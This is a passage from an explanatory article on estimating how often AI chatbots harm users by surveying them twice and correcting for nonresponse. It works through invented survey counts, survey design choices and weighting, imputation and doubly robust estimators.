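The provider knows everything on the right except d. It also knows that the two missing groups must add up to everyone who did not answer in round one:

m(1) + m(0) = 7,800.

For harmed users, a(1)/b(1) is 300/80 = 3.75. For unharmed users, a(0)/b(0) is 1,900/760 = 2.5. So the equation to solve is

300/(3.75 − d) + 1,900/(2.5 − d) = 7,800.

#### Finding d

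One way to find d is to try different values and see how many first-round nonrespondents each one implies.

| d | Harmed | Not harmed | Total who did not answer in round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 760 | 840 |
| 1 | 109 | 1,267 | 1,376 |
| 2 | 171 | 3,800 | 3,971 |
| 2.25 | 200 | 7,600 | 7,800 |
| 2.4 | 222 | 19,000 | 19,222 |

At d = 0, the only people missing after round one are the 840 who answered in round two. At d = 1, people are as likely to answer the second request as the first. Some older callback models use this assumption to get their extra equations. In slides for a talk about the newer method, Miao (2022) calls it untenable. Here it would imply a survey population of 3,576, but the provider knows it contacted 10,000 people. The correct value of d is 2.25.

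The equation is quadratic and has a second solution, d ≈ 3.72. This value would give 9,360 missing harmed users and −1,560 missing unharmed users. These add up to 7,800, but a group cannot have a negative number of people.

The same reasoning shows why there is never more than one possible value of d. Neither group can have negative odds of answering, so d must be below both 3.75 and 2.5. As d rises from 0 towards 2.5, the denominators shrink and both missing groups grow. Their total starts at 840 and increases without limit, so it equals 7,800 exactly once. Miao and colleagues prove uniqueness in the same way for other kinds of answers, such as income, where an integral over all possible values replaces the sum over two groups.

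#### Filling in the table

With d = 2.25, harmed users' odds of answering in round one are 3.75 − 2.25 = 1.5, so 300/1.5 = 200 of them did not answer in that round. For unharmed users the odds are 2.5 − 2.25 = 0.25, so 1,900/0.25 = 7,600 did not answer. Subtracting the people who answered in round two from these counts completes the bottom row.

| | Harmed | Not harmed | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
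| Answered in round one | 300 | 1,900 | 13.6% |
| Answered in round two | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |
| Never answered | 120 | 6,840 | 1.7% |
| Everyone | 500 | 9,500 | 5.0% |

The harm rate comes out at 5%, which is correct. The provider also learns that 60% of harmed users and 20% of unharmed users answered in round one. Of those who remained, 40% of harmed users and 10% of unharmed users answered in round two. The response odds ratio is 1.5/0.25 = 6.

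Weighting gives the same result. A harmed user has a 60% chance of answering in round one and, if they don't, a 40% chance of answering in round two, so their overall chance is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 76%. Dividing the 380 yeses by 0.76 gives 500 harmed users. Unharmed users have an overall chance of 28%, and dividing their 2,660 noes by 0.28 gives 9,500 unharmed users.

In the table, the harm rate falls from 13.6% in round one to 9.5% in round two, but it is only 1.7% among people who never answered, because harm again made people more likely to answer in round two. Among those who answered in round two, the odds of having been harmed are 80/760, or about 0.105. Dividing by the response odds ratio of 6 gives 0.0175, which is 120/6,840, the odds among people who never answered. The continuum of resistance in effect uses a ratio of 1 at this step, so it leaves the odds at 0.105 and overestimates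 the harm.

#### When harm keeps people quiet

The calculation also works when harmed people are less likely to answer. Suppose a different chatbot gives 2,000 of its 10,000 users a harmful output about something embarrassing. In round one, 400 harmed users and 4,800 unharmed users answer. In round two, 160 harmed users and 1,280 unharmed users answer. Only 8.4% of all answers are "yes", although 20% of users received a harmful output.

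Now a(1)/b(1) is 2.5 and a(0)/b(0) is 3.75, the reverse of the first survey, and d is again 2.25. The users missing from the first round are 400/0.25 = 1,600 harmed and 4,800/1.5 = 3,200 unharmed, which add up to the 4,800 who did not answer. In total, 400 + 1,600 = 2,000 users were harmed, so the harm rate is 20%. The response odds ratio is one sixth. The continuum of resistance would give 9.3%, less than half the true rate.

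The provider can tell the two situations apart by comparing the groups' values of a(y)/b(y). The harmed group's value is higher when harm encourages people to answer, because harmed people then respond disproportionately in round one, and lower when harm discourages them. If the two values are equal, the solution has a response odds ratio of 1 and no correction is needed.

These surveys have no sampling error because the counts match the underlying chances exactly. In practice, random variation in the counts would add error to the estimates of d and the harm rate. A provider with information on topics or model versions would also normally use an estimator that accounts for that information.

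### When the assumption is plausible

Miao and colleagues consider stableness of resistance plausible when people stay silent for a reason that does not change between the two requests, or when the requests are close together. Their example of such a reason is social stigma. Someone too embarrassed to discuss a conversation about an affair on Monday will probably feel much the same on Thursday. Being hard to reach could also be such a reason, if people are as hard to reach in the second round as in the first.

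Li and colleagues make a similar argument about elections. Interest in politics affects both whether people vote and whether they answer a survey about voting. If people's interest stays about the same for a few weeks and affects their second decision about answering as much as their first, the response odds ratio will be roughly stable. They simulated data in which an unobserved trait influenced both voting and response, and the ratios in the two rounds were close to equal. This supports the reasoning, but the simulation assumed that the trait's influence was stable, so it isn't evidence that real people behave this way.

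For AI harms, how much the ratio changes between requests depends largely on why harmed users answer or stay silent. Embarrassment may last, but annoyance at an invented citation could prompt an answer the same afternoon and be gone a week later, which would push the ratio towards 1 in the second round. Users may also gain a new reason to answer between requests, for example by finding out on Tuesday that Monday's advice was wrong. A shorter gap reduces both problems.

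#### Mixed populations

The ratio can change even if every individual's attitude stays the same. A reviewer of the turnout study gave the example of people who always answer the first request. None of them remain in round two, so the population in that round differs from the original one.

Suppose that 10% of the invented users always answer, whether or not they were harmed. They account for 50 of the 300 yeses and 950 of the 1,900 noes in round one. The other 450 harmed users give 250 yeses, so their odds of answering are 250/200 = 1.25. The other 8,550 unharmed users give 950 noes, so their odds are 950/7,600 = 0.125. The response odds ratio among these less eager users is therefore 10. The ratio for everyone in round one is still 6, because it includes the people who answer regardless of harm. Only the less eager users are left in round two, and if harm affects them as before, the ratio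 rises to 10.

Li and colleagues say that the assumption can still be a good approximation if few people always answer. They also suggest measuring the traits that separate the groups. For instance, a chatbot provider that knows which users have answered its previous surveys could do the calculation separately for those users.

#### Why use odds?

A provider could also assume that some other measure of harm's effect is stable, such as the ratio of the two groups' chances of answering rather than the ratio of their odds. Li and colleagues note that this assumption could supply the missing equation for a yes-or-no question too.

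The estimate depends on whether the provider assumes a stable odds ratio or a stable relative chance of answering. In the invented survey, harmed users are three times as likely as unharmed users to answer in round one and four times as likely in round two, so their relative chance changes even though the odds ratio does not. If the provider assumed a stable relative chance, the same four counts would give about 640 harmed users and a harm rate of 6.4%.

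Li and colleagues prefer odds ratios because they can prove the solution is unique and find the assumption easier to interpret in election surveys. An odds ratio can also stay constant whatever the general response rate, whereas harmed people cannot be three times as likely to answer if 40% of unharmed people do. But this doesn't mean that the odds ratio between the two groups is more stable in practice than the ratio of their chances of answering. A difference of 1.4 percentage points is also large when the harm rate is 5%.

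#### What the answers cannot confirm

Miao and colleagues stress that nobody can test stableness of resistance with the survey data alone. For a yes-or-no question, this follows from the derivation. If both groups answer in both rounds and some people never answer, the total implied by d = 0 is too small. Increasing d raises that total without limit, so some value of d must fit. Any counts from such a survey are therefore consistent with the assumption, even if it is false.

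The data can provide a narrower test, of whether answers are missing at random in both rounds. If they are, harm has no effect on response in either round, so the odds ratio is 1 both times and therefore stable. An estimated ratio that differs from 1 by more than chance would explain is thus good evidence that answers are not missing at random in both rounds, even if the estimate itself is wrong.

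Confidence in the harm rate has to come from knowledge of the users and how the provider contacted them. Suppose the true harm rate is 5% but annoyance fades, so the response odds ratio falls from 6 to 3 and only 50 harmed users answer in round two instead of 80. The equation would still have exactly one admissible solution, but that solution would put the harm rate at 3.8%.

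## Asking AI users for a verdict more than once

The calculation needs answers from the same group of people in two rounds of contact, plus a count of everyone who stayed silent. A "report" button supplies neither, so a provider has to plan the rounds before it contacts anyone. The turnout survey that Li and colleagues analysed is a good model. The survey team picked 8,000 addresses, mailed the first invitation on 1 February 2021, and sent replacement questionnaires on 2 and 30 March to people who had not replied. It closed the survey on 1 June with 3,779 completed questionnaires. The team removed 168 cases, such as undeliverable addresses and people who had died, and counted everyone else whether or not they replied.

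An AI provider can follow the same steps. It draws a random sample, asks everyone in it the same question, records what happened to each request, asks those who did not reply again, and stops after a number of rounds set in advance.

### Drawing the sample

The provider should sample from its conversation logs rather than its list of current account holders, because that list omits people who have already left. A random sample of conversations directly gives a harm rate per conversation. If the provider instead samples users and asks each about one randomly chosen conversation, it has to weight each answer by that user's number of conversations to estimate the same rate. For example, it has to count the answer from a user with 40 conversations 40 times.

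The sample must then stay fixed. Microsoft (2026) announced surveys that organisations can send to a defined population of users of Copilot, its AI assistant, without keeping a list of recipients. The software selects recipients from current usage data. This is convenient for a single survey, but an organisation that wanted to contact the same people again would have to save a list of them. Otherwise the second request could miss people who had stopped using Copilot and reach others who never got the first.

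### Choosing the question

Both harmed and unharmed people need to be able to answer. A provider could ask, "Did this conversation contain anything false, dangerous or otherwise harmful to you?" and offer "yes", "no" and "not sure" as equally easy choices. The provider should record "not sure" separately from nonresponse.

People who had no trouble may skip a question about harm because they assume the survey is not for them. The method can still work if this effect is the same in both rounds. A softer question such as "How did this conversation go?" might attract a wider range of people, but it measures satisfaction, and users sometimes like conversations that harm them.

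The provider also has to decide how much to ask about:

- **One output.** The provider can compare the answer with an exact piece of text. But in the example from the start, only 0.5% of outputs were harmful, so 10,000 requests would reach about 50 people with a harmful output. The user may not remember the output either.
- **One conversation.** At a harm rate of 5%, the same 10,000 requests would reach about 500 people with a harmful conversation. A link to the conversation helps them remember it.
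- **The past month.** This picks up more harm per request, including harm that took a while to appear. It gives a rate per user, it relies on memory, and nobody can easily check the answer against a transcript.

If the provider asks about a month, it should name the dates, because "the past month" covers different days in a request sent on 5 June than in one sent on 12 June.

### Asking in the product or by email

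A prompt inside the product reaches people while they are using it. Prisma, a database software company, says this is why it asks developers for ratings in the command line instead of by email. But users who do not come back will not see a second prompt. Email can reach them if the provider has their address and permission to use it, though many will not open the message.

Using both prompts and email in both rounds avoids a switch between channels, which may affect harmed and unharmed users differently. For example, someone who stopped using a chatbot because it gave them bad advice might never have seen a first-round prompt but might gladly answer a second-round email. Switching from prompts to email would then raise the harmed group's odds of responding more than the unharmed group's.

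### Recording every attempt

The table shows the minimum information to record for each person in the sample. The example is an invented user who dismissed the first request and answered the second.

| Item | Example | Why the provider needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the person, and the conversation or dates in question | User 417, conversation of 3 June | To link the two rounds |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 100 | To weight the answers |
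| Characteristics known for everyone | Health topic, model version | To allow for differences between groups |
| Date, channel and wording of each request | 5 and 9 June, in the app, same wording | To check that the requests were comparable |
| Result of each request | Dismissed, then answered | To count silence and separate its causes |
| Account status at each request | Open, open | To identify people who left |
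| Answer | Yes | To classify the person as harmed or unharmed |
| Date the person noticed the problem | 4 June | To detect harm noticed between rounds |

Six codes are useful for recording the result of each request: not delivered, delivered with no sign that the person saw it, seen but ignored, dismissed, refused all further requests, and answered. Recording only "answered" or "did not answer" is not enough. Miao and colleagues treat each attempt as a success or a failure, and they list refusal and failure to make contact among the distinctions their model does not yet make.

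#### Why unread prompts matter

Suppose that, in both rounds, 75% of harmed users and 25% of unharmed users who see a request answer it, and that chance alone determines who sees each request. If 80% see the first request, then 60% of all harmed users and 20% of all unharmed users answer it, which matches the invented survey. Now suppose the provider displays the second request less prominently and only 40% see it. The shares who answer drop to 30% and 10%, so the second round brings in 60 yeses and 760 noes.

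Among people who see the request, harm affects the odds of responding as much as before, but the response odds ratio among everyone contacted has fallen from 6 to 3.9. A provider that treated every unread prompt as a refusal would estimate a harm rate of 4.1% instead of 5%.

With separate codes, the provider can limit the calculation to the 8,000 people who saw the first prompt. Of these, 300 said yes, 1,900 said no and 5,800 did not answer. Only 40% of the 5,800 saw the second prompt, to which 30 said yes and 570 said no. Dividing these two numbers by 0.4 gives 75 and 1,425, the answers the provider would expect if all 5,800 had seen the second prompt. The formula then gives 400 harmed users out of 8,000, which is the correct 5%.

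This repair works only if harm doesn't affect who sees the prompts, so it would fail if harmed users opened the app less often. Whether a user saw a prompt is also partly a guess, because software can record that the prompt appeared on a screen but not that anyone read it. Typing or scrolling while the prompt was visible is better evidence that the user saw it, but not proof.

### Asking the silent people again

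In the turnout survey, four weeks passed between the first invitation and the first replacement questionnaire. A chatbot provider can follow up within days and has good reason to, because users forget conversations and news about the product can change who wants to answer. If OpenAI had sent a first request before it withdrew its flawed GPT-4o update and a second afterwards, some users would have learned in between that their chatbot had been at fault.

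Log deletion also limits the gap between requests, because a second request that links to the original conversation has to arrive before that conversation is deleted. According to *Data usage*, Anthropic normally keeps data for 30 days from business users of Claude Code, its coding assistant, and from consumers who do not let it use their data to improve its models. But a gap of only a few hours would mostly reach people who were still busy with whatever kept them from answering the first time. Three to seven days seems a reasonable starting point for a chatbot that people use most days, although no published study has compared gaps for this purpose.

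The question and the possible answers should be identical in both rounds, so that "yes" means the same thing. The message around them can change a little. For example, adding "We haven't heard from you yet" may make everyone more or less willing to reply, which the method allows. But adding "We especially want to hear from people who had a problem" would probably raise harmed users' odds of replying more than other people's, which would break the stableness of resistance assumption.

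Two rounds are enough for the estimate. More can be worthwhile, but the provider should choose the number before it sees any answers, or it will be tempted to stop when the rate looks good. Interviewers for the US Consumer Expenditure Survey made up to about 30 attempts to reach a household, but a chatbot that asked that often would drive its users away. A round can contain more than one message, as long as the provider decides in advance where each round ends. In the turnout survey, both replacement questionnaires belonged to the second round, and the team also sent reminder postcards on 16 February and 5 April.

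### What can change between the two requests

#### Harmed users leave

Suppose a quarter of the 500 harmed users in the invented survey delete their accounts between the rounds. Of these 125 people, 75 had already said yes and 50 had not answered. The remaining 150 harmed users who had not answered respond to the second request at the usual rate of 40%, which gives 60 yeses instead of 80. The four counts are the same as with the unread prompts, so a provider that ignores the departures again gets an estimate of 4.1%.

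If it has recorded account status, it can set aside everyone who left, including those who had answered, and do the calculation for the rest. The remaining users gave 225 yeses and 1,900 noes in the first round, with 7,750 not answering, and 60 yeses and 760 noes in the second. The formula gives 375 harmed users among them. Adding the 75 departed users who said yes makes 450, and the 50 who left without answering could bring the total to 500. The harm rate is therefore between 4.5% and 5%. Unharmed users also leave, and each user who leaves without answering widens this range.

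#### Users discover the harm later

Late discovery can distort the estimate much more. Suppose 100 of the 500 harmed users do not notice the problem until after the first request. Until then they behave like unharmed users, so 20 answer "no" and 80 stay silent. By the second request those 80 know about the harm, and 32 of them answer "yes".

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Round one | 240 | 1,920 |
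| Round two | 96 | 760 |

With 7,840 people silent after the first round, these counts give an estimated harm rate of 11.9%, more than twice the true rate. The late yeses make harmed people look reluctant to answer, so the formula counts many of the silent people as harmed.

Knowing when each person noticed the problem largely fixes this. The provider can recode the 32 people who noticed after the first request as "no", since they would have said that at the time. The estimate becomes 3.9%, close to the 4% of users who had noticed harm by the first request. This is a narrower quantity because it leaves out harm that people noticed later. Some people will also misremember the date.

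Waiting before the first request also helps, because users will have discovered more harms by then. The right wait depends on the harm, since a user can find an invented citation within minutes, while bad advice about a relationship or a tax return might take months to show. Some faults are hard to find even for the people who build the product. Anthropic took more than a week to discover and confirm the root cause of one Claude Code bug, which appeared only in stale sessions. When a company publicly explains a bug like that, many users may realise on the same day that the product caused a problem they had blamed on chance or their own mistake. A provider should avoid publishing such an explanation between rounds if it can, but should never delay a safety warning to protect a survey.

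#### Refusals harden

A person who closes a prompt once may just be busy. A second prompt can turn mild impatience into a firm refusal, particularly if it interrupts their work. The blog post *Disable “How is Claude doing this session” feedback prompts in Claude Code* describes the survey as popping up "mid-flow" and gives the setting that turns it off.

The estimate is unaffected if asking again makes harmed and unharmed users equally more resistant to answering, but it is too low if harmed users become more resistant than unharmed users. It could also be too high, since users with nothing to report have the least reason to put up with a second request.

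A provider can reasonably treat a dismissal as "not now" and ask once more, but it has to respect "don't ask again". It cannot handle people who opt out in the same way as people who left, because both respondents and nonrespondents can leave, while someone who answers the first request has no need to refuse a second. The provider could scale up the second-round answers to account for opt-outs, as it did for unread prompts, but only if opting out is unrelated to harm. That is doubtful, because a bad conversation may lead someone to opt out.

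### Rating prompts that already exist

Several products already prompt users for ratings. Claude Code sometimes displays the question "How is Claude doing this session?", and users can rate the session or choose "Dismiss". Anthropic says that it records both ratings and dismissals, but that neither response sends it the conversation. Users may then see a separate request to share the transcript, which includes the option "Don't ask again". Users and organisations can turn off the survey or set the probability that it appears.

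Organisations that use Claude Code can collect survey events in their own monitoring systems. Anthropic's documentation lists one event for when a survey appears and another for when the user responds, linked by a shared code, so an organisation can count the people who saw the question and did not respond. The events also include times and codes for the session and the user. For people who work without a Claude account, the user code normally identifies an installation of the software, so somebody with two computers could appear as two people.

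That covers much of the minimum record. The main omission is a second request about the same session. When the question appears again, it refers to the later session, so it is another first round rather than a callback. The question is also about general satisfaction, not harm. To turn the feature into a callback survey, Anthropic would have to add a question about harm and repeat it to people who had not answered, still referring to the same session.

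HeyGen, an AI video company, has a rating bar in its HyperFrames tool that first appears in a user's tenth session and then every ten sessions, including after the user submits a rating or dismisses it. The bar disappears after 20 seconds if the user ignores it, so many "ignored" bars may have appeared while the user was looking at something else. Prisma waits longer. If a user presses Enter without typing a rating, its prompt doesn't appear again on that machine for at least three months. These pauses spare users frequent prompts, but they are much too long for asking a second time about the same experience.

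An ignored prompt can also be a deliberate refusal. In 2025, a blog post titled *Don’t even “Dismiss” the “How is Claude doing this session?” prompt* warned that dismissing the question counted as feedback and might give Anthropic access to the conversation. Anthropic's current documentation contradicts this, but a user who believed it would have deliberately ignored the prompt. A log would show the same event for that user as for one who was away from the screen.

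According to Microsoft, the setting that lets users receive surveys inside Microsoft 365 apps is on by default. An organisation's administrators can see the feedback Microsoft collects from their users. Documentation for some coding tools instead describes feedback that users volunteer. Cline logs thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of tasks, and OpenAI's Codex sends feedback only when a user runs a feedback command and confirms it, according to *Codex Telemetry*. Volunteered feedback doesn't record which users could have answered but didn't.

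### Providers and outside bodies

A provider is much better placed to collect callbacks than anyone else. It can draw the sample from its own logs, contact people inside the product, see who has stopped using it, and look up the topic and model version for people who never answer. It can also link survey answers to accounts. Anthropic already does this with Anthropic Interviewer, a research tool for Claude's consumer users that collects account data and timestamps along with people's answers. A provider may also have clues about the mood of users who don't answer. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes code that Anthropic accidentally leaked on 31 March 2026 and that appears to scan users' prompts for signs of frustration.

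But a provider also has an interest in a low harm rate, and it chooses the wording and timing of the requests and the definition of harm. Publishing these choices before the first request would make it harder for the provider to change them later.

An outside body usually has no list of users to sample from. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited people for their ChatGPT survey through social media, online forums, a Discord server and Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Their respondents were mostly men, and more than three quarters were aged 18 to 34. This was a sensible way to learn why people give feedback, but it could not have allowed callbacks, because nobody knows who saw the posts and did not respond.

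A regulator or research institute could instead send invitations to a random sample of addresses. The first invitation would ideally include the question about harm, so that each attempt to recruit someone is also a round of contact. Many researchers would recruit a panel first and ask about harm later, but callbacks within the panel can correct only for members who stop responding, not for people who refused to join. Sampling addresses would be expensive if only a small share of households used the chatbot.

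The outside body would also know little about people who did not reply. Li and colleagues lacked the age, gender and other personal characteristics of everyone who did not return their questionnaire. They proved that knowing how these characteristics are distributed in the whole population is enough, and they took the distribution from census data. A study of harm among all adults could do the same. But a census does not break down the users of a particular chatbot, so the provider would have to publish that breakdown or the researchers would have to estimate it from another large survey.

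Official reporting schemes would not fill this gap. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) argue for a government system that collects reports of harmful events from AI companies and users, partly because regulators know far less about AI products than their developers do. They describe such systems as passive monitoring and note that active monitoring needs money up front. A callback survey is active monitoring, so it would have to be funded from the same scarce money. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year.

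An organisation that uses an AI system, such as a hospital, falls in between. Dai and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that collects staff reports about an AI tool for writing medical notes, along with the notes and the staff's edits. The hospital knows which staff use the tool and can ask each of them twice, but they may be reluctant to admit to their employer that they signed a note containing an error.

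A provider and an outside body could also divide the work. The provider would draw the sample, deliver both requests and record what happened to each one. Users would send their answers straight to the outside body, under a code for each person. The outside body would then have a complete list of the people contacted and some facts about those who didn't answer, and users could answer without the provider seeing what they said. The outside body would still have to trust the provider to draw the sample honestly and record every attempt, unless it had the right to inspect the logs.

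## Calculating the rate and its margin of error

The algebra that recovered the 5% treats all 10,000 invented users as one group. A real provider also knows the topic, language and model version of each conversation. It should use this information, because the response odds ratio then has to be stable only within each kind of conversation. Repeating the algebra separately for each kind would leave too few yes answers in each group. Twenty topics, five languages and three model versions make 300 groups, so the survey's 380 yes answers would average little more than one per group.

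The provider therefore needs statistical models that pool information across the groups. Miao and colleagues offer three estimators built from such models. All three give 5% in the invented survey, but they differ in which mistakes would make them inaccurate.

### Four models

Let π₁ be the chance that a person answers in round one, and π₂ the chance that someone who stayed silent in round one answers in round two. Both can depend on the known characteristics X and on harm, Y. Under stableness of resistance,

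log(odds of answering in round one) = A₁(X) + Γ(X, Y)

log(odds of answering in round two) = A₂(X) + Γ(X, Y).

Γ is zero for unharmed people, so A₁ and A₂ describe how willing unharmed people are to answer each request. For harmed people, Γ is the logarithm of the response odds ratio. The fourth quantity, f₂(X), is the share of people answering in round two who were harmed. These four quantities and the counts determine everything else, including the harm rate among people who never answer.

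| Model | Value in the invented survey | Weighting | Imputation | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, unharmed people's response in round one | Odds of 0.25 | Must be right | Must be right | Must be right |
| Γ, effect of harm on response | Odds ratio of 6 | Must be right | Must be right | Must be right |
| A₂, unharmed people's response in round two | Odds of 0.11 | Must be right | Not used | At least one of these two must be right |
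| f₂, harm among second-round answers | 9.5% | Not used | Must be right | At least one of these two must be right |

Each of these is a single number when there is only one group, but with many characteristics each becomes a formula, usually a logistic regression, that the provider has to choose, and the provider may choose a poor one.

### Weighting the answers

The first estimator divides each answer by the chance of getting it, as in the earlier calculation, but that chance can now vary with X. Over both rounds it is p = π₁ + (1 − π₁)π₂, so

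harm rate = (1/N) × the sum of Y/p over everyone who answered,

where N is the number of people contacted. The provider finds the response chances by requiring the weighted answers to balance in three ways:

- First-round answers, each divided by π₁, must add up to the whole sample: 300/0.6 + 1,900/0.2 = 10,000.
- Second-round answers, each divided by π₂, must add up to everyone who was silent after round one: 80/0.4 + 760/0.1 = 7,800.
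- Both rounds must imply the same number of harmed people who were silent after round one. Round two gives 80/0.4 = 200, and round one gives 300 × 0.4/0.6 = 200.

Three conditions are enough to determine the three unknowns A₁, A₂ and Γ. When the provider adds topic to the models, the first two conditions must also hold for each topic. For example, the sample has 2,000 health conversations, so the weighted first-round answers about health must add up to 2,000.

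Kim and Im's earlier estimator is a special case of Miao and colleagues' estimator. Kim and Im's can be biased if topic affects response differently in the two rounds, while Miao and colleagues' allows for that difference.

### Filling in the missing answers

The second estimator leaves the observed answers alone and predicts the missing ones. It uses the step that linked the last two rows of the completed table, dividing second-round respondents' odds of having been harmed by the response odds ratio. Statisticians call this tilting. With X included, the formula for a yes-or-no answer is

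P(harmed | never answered, X) = (f₂/θ) / (f₂/θ + 1 − f₂), where θ = exp(Γ).

The provider solves for the values of A₁ and Γ that make the filled-in total match the weighted first-round total. In the invented survey, the 380 yeses plus the 120 filled-in ones must equal 300/0.6, which is 500. The corresponding totals must also match for all users, and for each topic if the model includes topic.

This calculation uses f₂ instead of A₂. Because f₂ describes people whose answers the provider has, the provider can check whether the model fits those answers.

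### Combining the two

The third estimator makes a prediction for everybody and then corrects it with the weighted errors of the people who answered:

harm rate = the average over the whole sample of h(X) + w × (Y − h(X)).

Here h(X) is a prediction from the tilted second-round answers, and w is a weight that is zero for people who never answered. In the version that Li and colleagues used for their turnout study, h is the prediction in the formula above. The weight is 1 for first-round answers and 1/π₂ for second-round answers, because the second-round answers represent everyone who did not answer in the first round.

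If the response models are right, the weighted respondents represent the whole sample, and the correction cancels any error in h. If f₂ is right instead, the errors that a wrong A₂ introduces into the weights average out to zero. Statisticians call such an estimator *doubly robust*, and the provider can use it without knowing which of the two models is wrong.

The protection applies only to round two. All three estimators require A₁ and Γ to be correct, because f₂ and A₂ contain no information about who answered the first request.

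Miao and colleagues use different weights, which make the estimate as precise as their assumptions allow when all four models are right. They weight a second-round answer by 1/π₂² and a first-round answer by 1/π₁ − (1 − π₁)/(π₁π₂). They also use a different h, which gives more influence to people who were unlikely to answer in round two. Their estimator can still be less precise than the other two, which assume more.

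For harmed people in the invented survey, these weights are 6.25 in round two and zero in round one. The round-one weight is zero because an extra yes in that round has two effects that happen to cancel at these response rates. It adds one harmed person to the count, but it also raises the estimated response rate among harmed people, which lowers the estimated number who did not answer.

### How the estimators performed in simulations

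Li and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated populations with a yes-or-no answer. They ran 1,000 simulations of 5,000 people in each of four scenarios. Each person had two characteristics, and the response odds ratio ranged from 0.4 to 4.5 across the scenarios. To make a model wrong, they generated the data from the squares of the characteristics but fitted the model to the characteristics themselves.

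A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95% of simulations. The table shows how often the intervals did.

| Second-round models that were right | Weighting | Imputation | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 95.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% |
| Only f₂ | 0.0% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Only A₂ | 95.0% | 16.6% | 95.5% |
| Neither | 22.6% | 58.4% | 34.2% |

The doubly robust intervals worked whenever at least one of the two models was right. When both were wrong, they did worse than imputation alone, so both models still need care. Miao and colleagues found similar results with a continuous outcome and 3,000 people per simulation. Coverage was about 95% when at least one model was right and 30% when neither was. They recommend trying several models.

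When methods assumed the answers were missing at random, their intervals contained the true value at most 1.3% of the time in any scenario, even though Li and colleagues gave them everyone's characteristics and the number of contact attempts. Recording contact attempts does not help if the analysis treats them as just another characteristic.

However, these conditions are favourable for the three callback estimators. A₁ and Γ had the right form in every scenario, and "yes" was a common answer. Roughly four in ten second-round respondents gave it in the first scenario, so the results provide little evidence about harms that affect one user in 200.

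### When characteristics are missing too

All three estimators, as Miao and colleagues define them, require the characteristics X for everyone contacted. If some characteristics are missing for people who never answered, analysts can instead use the known distribution of those characteristics in the population, as the turnout study did with census data.

Suppose an outside body learns a conversation's topic only if the person answers, but the provider publishes the share of conversations about health, which is 20%. Of 10,000 people contacted, about 2,000 should have had a health conversation. If 520 of them answered in round one and 184 in round two, the outside body can calculate that about 1,296 never answered, without knowing who they were.

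It can now do the calculation for health alone. With 180 yeses and 340 noes in round one, and 48 yeses and 136 noes in round two, the formula gives 300 harmful conversations, or 15% of health conversations. The other topics add 200, so the overall rate is again 5%.

The three estimators use the same subtraction in their balancing conditions, where the population's characteristics replace the sample's. The response odds ratio still has to be stable for harm, but not for the missing characteristics. The earlier theory would have required that too, so age, for example, would have had to affect response equally in both rounds.

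For AI systems, the population figures could come from logs or account data. The estimator determines how much detail the provider must publish. With simple logistic models, weighting needs only the share of conversations in each category, such as the share about health and the share from users over 60. Imputation and the doubly robust method average a prediction over all combinations of categories, so they also need the share in each combination, such as conversations about health from users over 60.

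The figures must describe the same population as the sample. If a few people have most of the health conversations, health could account for 20% of conversations but only 8% of users, and using the 8% figure for a sample of conversations would bias the result. The categories must also match. A user may consider a question about sleep a health question when a log classifier puts it under lifestyle.

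### The margin of error

A different random sample of 10,000 users would give somewhat different counts. For the invented survey, the standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies between samples, is about 0.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 3.9% to 6.1%.

This estimate is much less precise than it would have been if all 10,000 users had answered, which would have given a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. Asking 10,000 people twice, with these response rates, is about as precise as getting an answer from everyone in a random sample of 1,450.

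The 80 harmed users who answered in round two account for about 95% of the estimate's variance, because each of them is counted about six times. The 1,900 users who answered no in round one add very little. If 90 harmed users had answered in round two instead of 80, the estimate would be 5.8%, and with 70 it would be 4.5%.

The estimate is far less precise when being harmed makes people less likely to respond. In the earlier example of an embarrassing harm, 2,000 of 10,000 users (20%) were harmed, but only 10% of those still silent answered the second request. The standard error is 3.9 percentage points. The harm is four times as common as before, but the margin of error is almost seven times as wide.

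### When harm is ten times rarer

Suppose only 50 of the 10,000 users receive a harmful output, and everyone responds at the same rates as before. Then 30 harmed and 1,990 unharmed users answer in round one, and 8 harmed and 796 unharmed users answer in round two. The formula gives the correct rate of 0.5%.

Now suppose the second-round count of harmed users differs from 8 by chance, and the other three counts stay the same.

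| Harmed users who answer in round two | Their estimated odds of answering in round one | Estimated harmed users | Harm rate | Response odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.75 | 41 | 0.4% | 11 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 50 | 0.5% | 6 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 70 | 0.7% | 3 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 149 | 1.5% | 1 |
| 13 | 0.07 | 452 | 4.5% | 0.27 |
| 14 | 0.01 | 2,613 | 26% | 0.03 |

Six extra answers among 10,000 people raise the estimate from 0.5% to 26%. Chance alone can produce an increase this large. A count that averages 8 is 12 or higher in about 11% of samples, 13 or higher in 6%, and 14 or higher in 3%.

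The reason lies in the formula for harmed users who did not answer in round one:

m(1) = a(1) / (a(1)/b(1) − d).

At the true harm rate, almost all the silent users are unharmed, so d, the factor by which the odds fall between rounds, is very close to the 2.25 given by the unharmed counts alone. With 8 harmed answers in round two, a(1)/b(1) is 30/8 = 3.75, and the denominator, a(1)/b(1) − d, is about 1.5. With 12 harmed answers, the denominator falls to about 0.25. With 13, the ratio is 2.31 and the denominator is only about 0.07.

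With 14 yeses in round two, the ratio falls to 2.14, below 2.25. Since the denominator can't be negative, d has to fall to 2.13. The formula then gives only about 5,400 silent unharmed users instead of 7,960, and adds 2,583 silent harmed ones. The only evidence in the survey for these harmed users is the six extra yeses in round two.

The equation's second, inadmissible solution is also close to the correct one. With 13 harmed answers, the correct value of d is 2.237, but 2.318 also solves the equation and implies −2,946 silent harmed users. Software that accepts any solution could return either, so the provider has to check for negative user counts.

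### Choosing an interval

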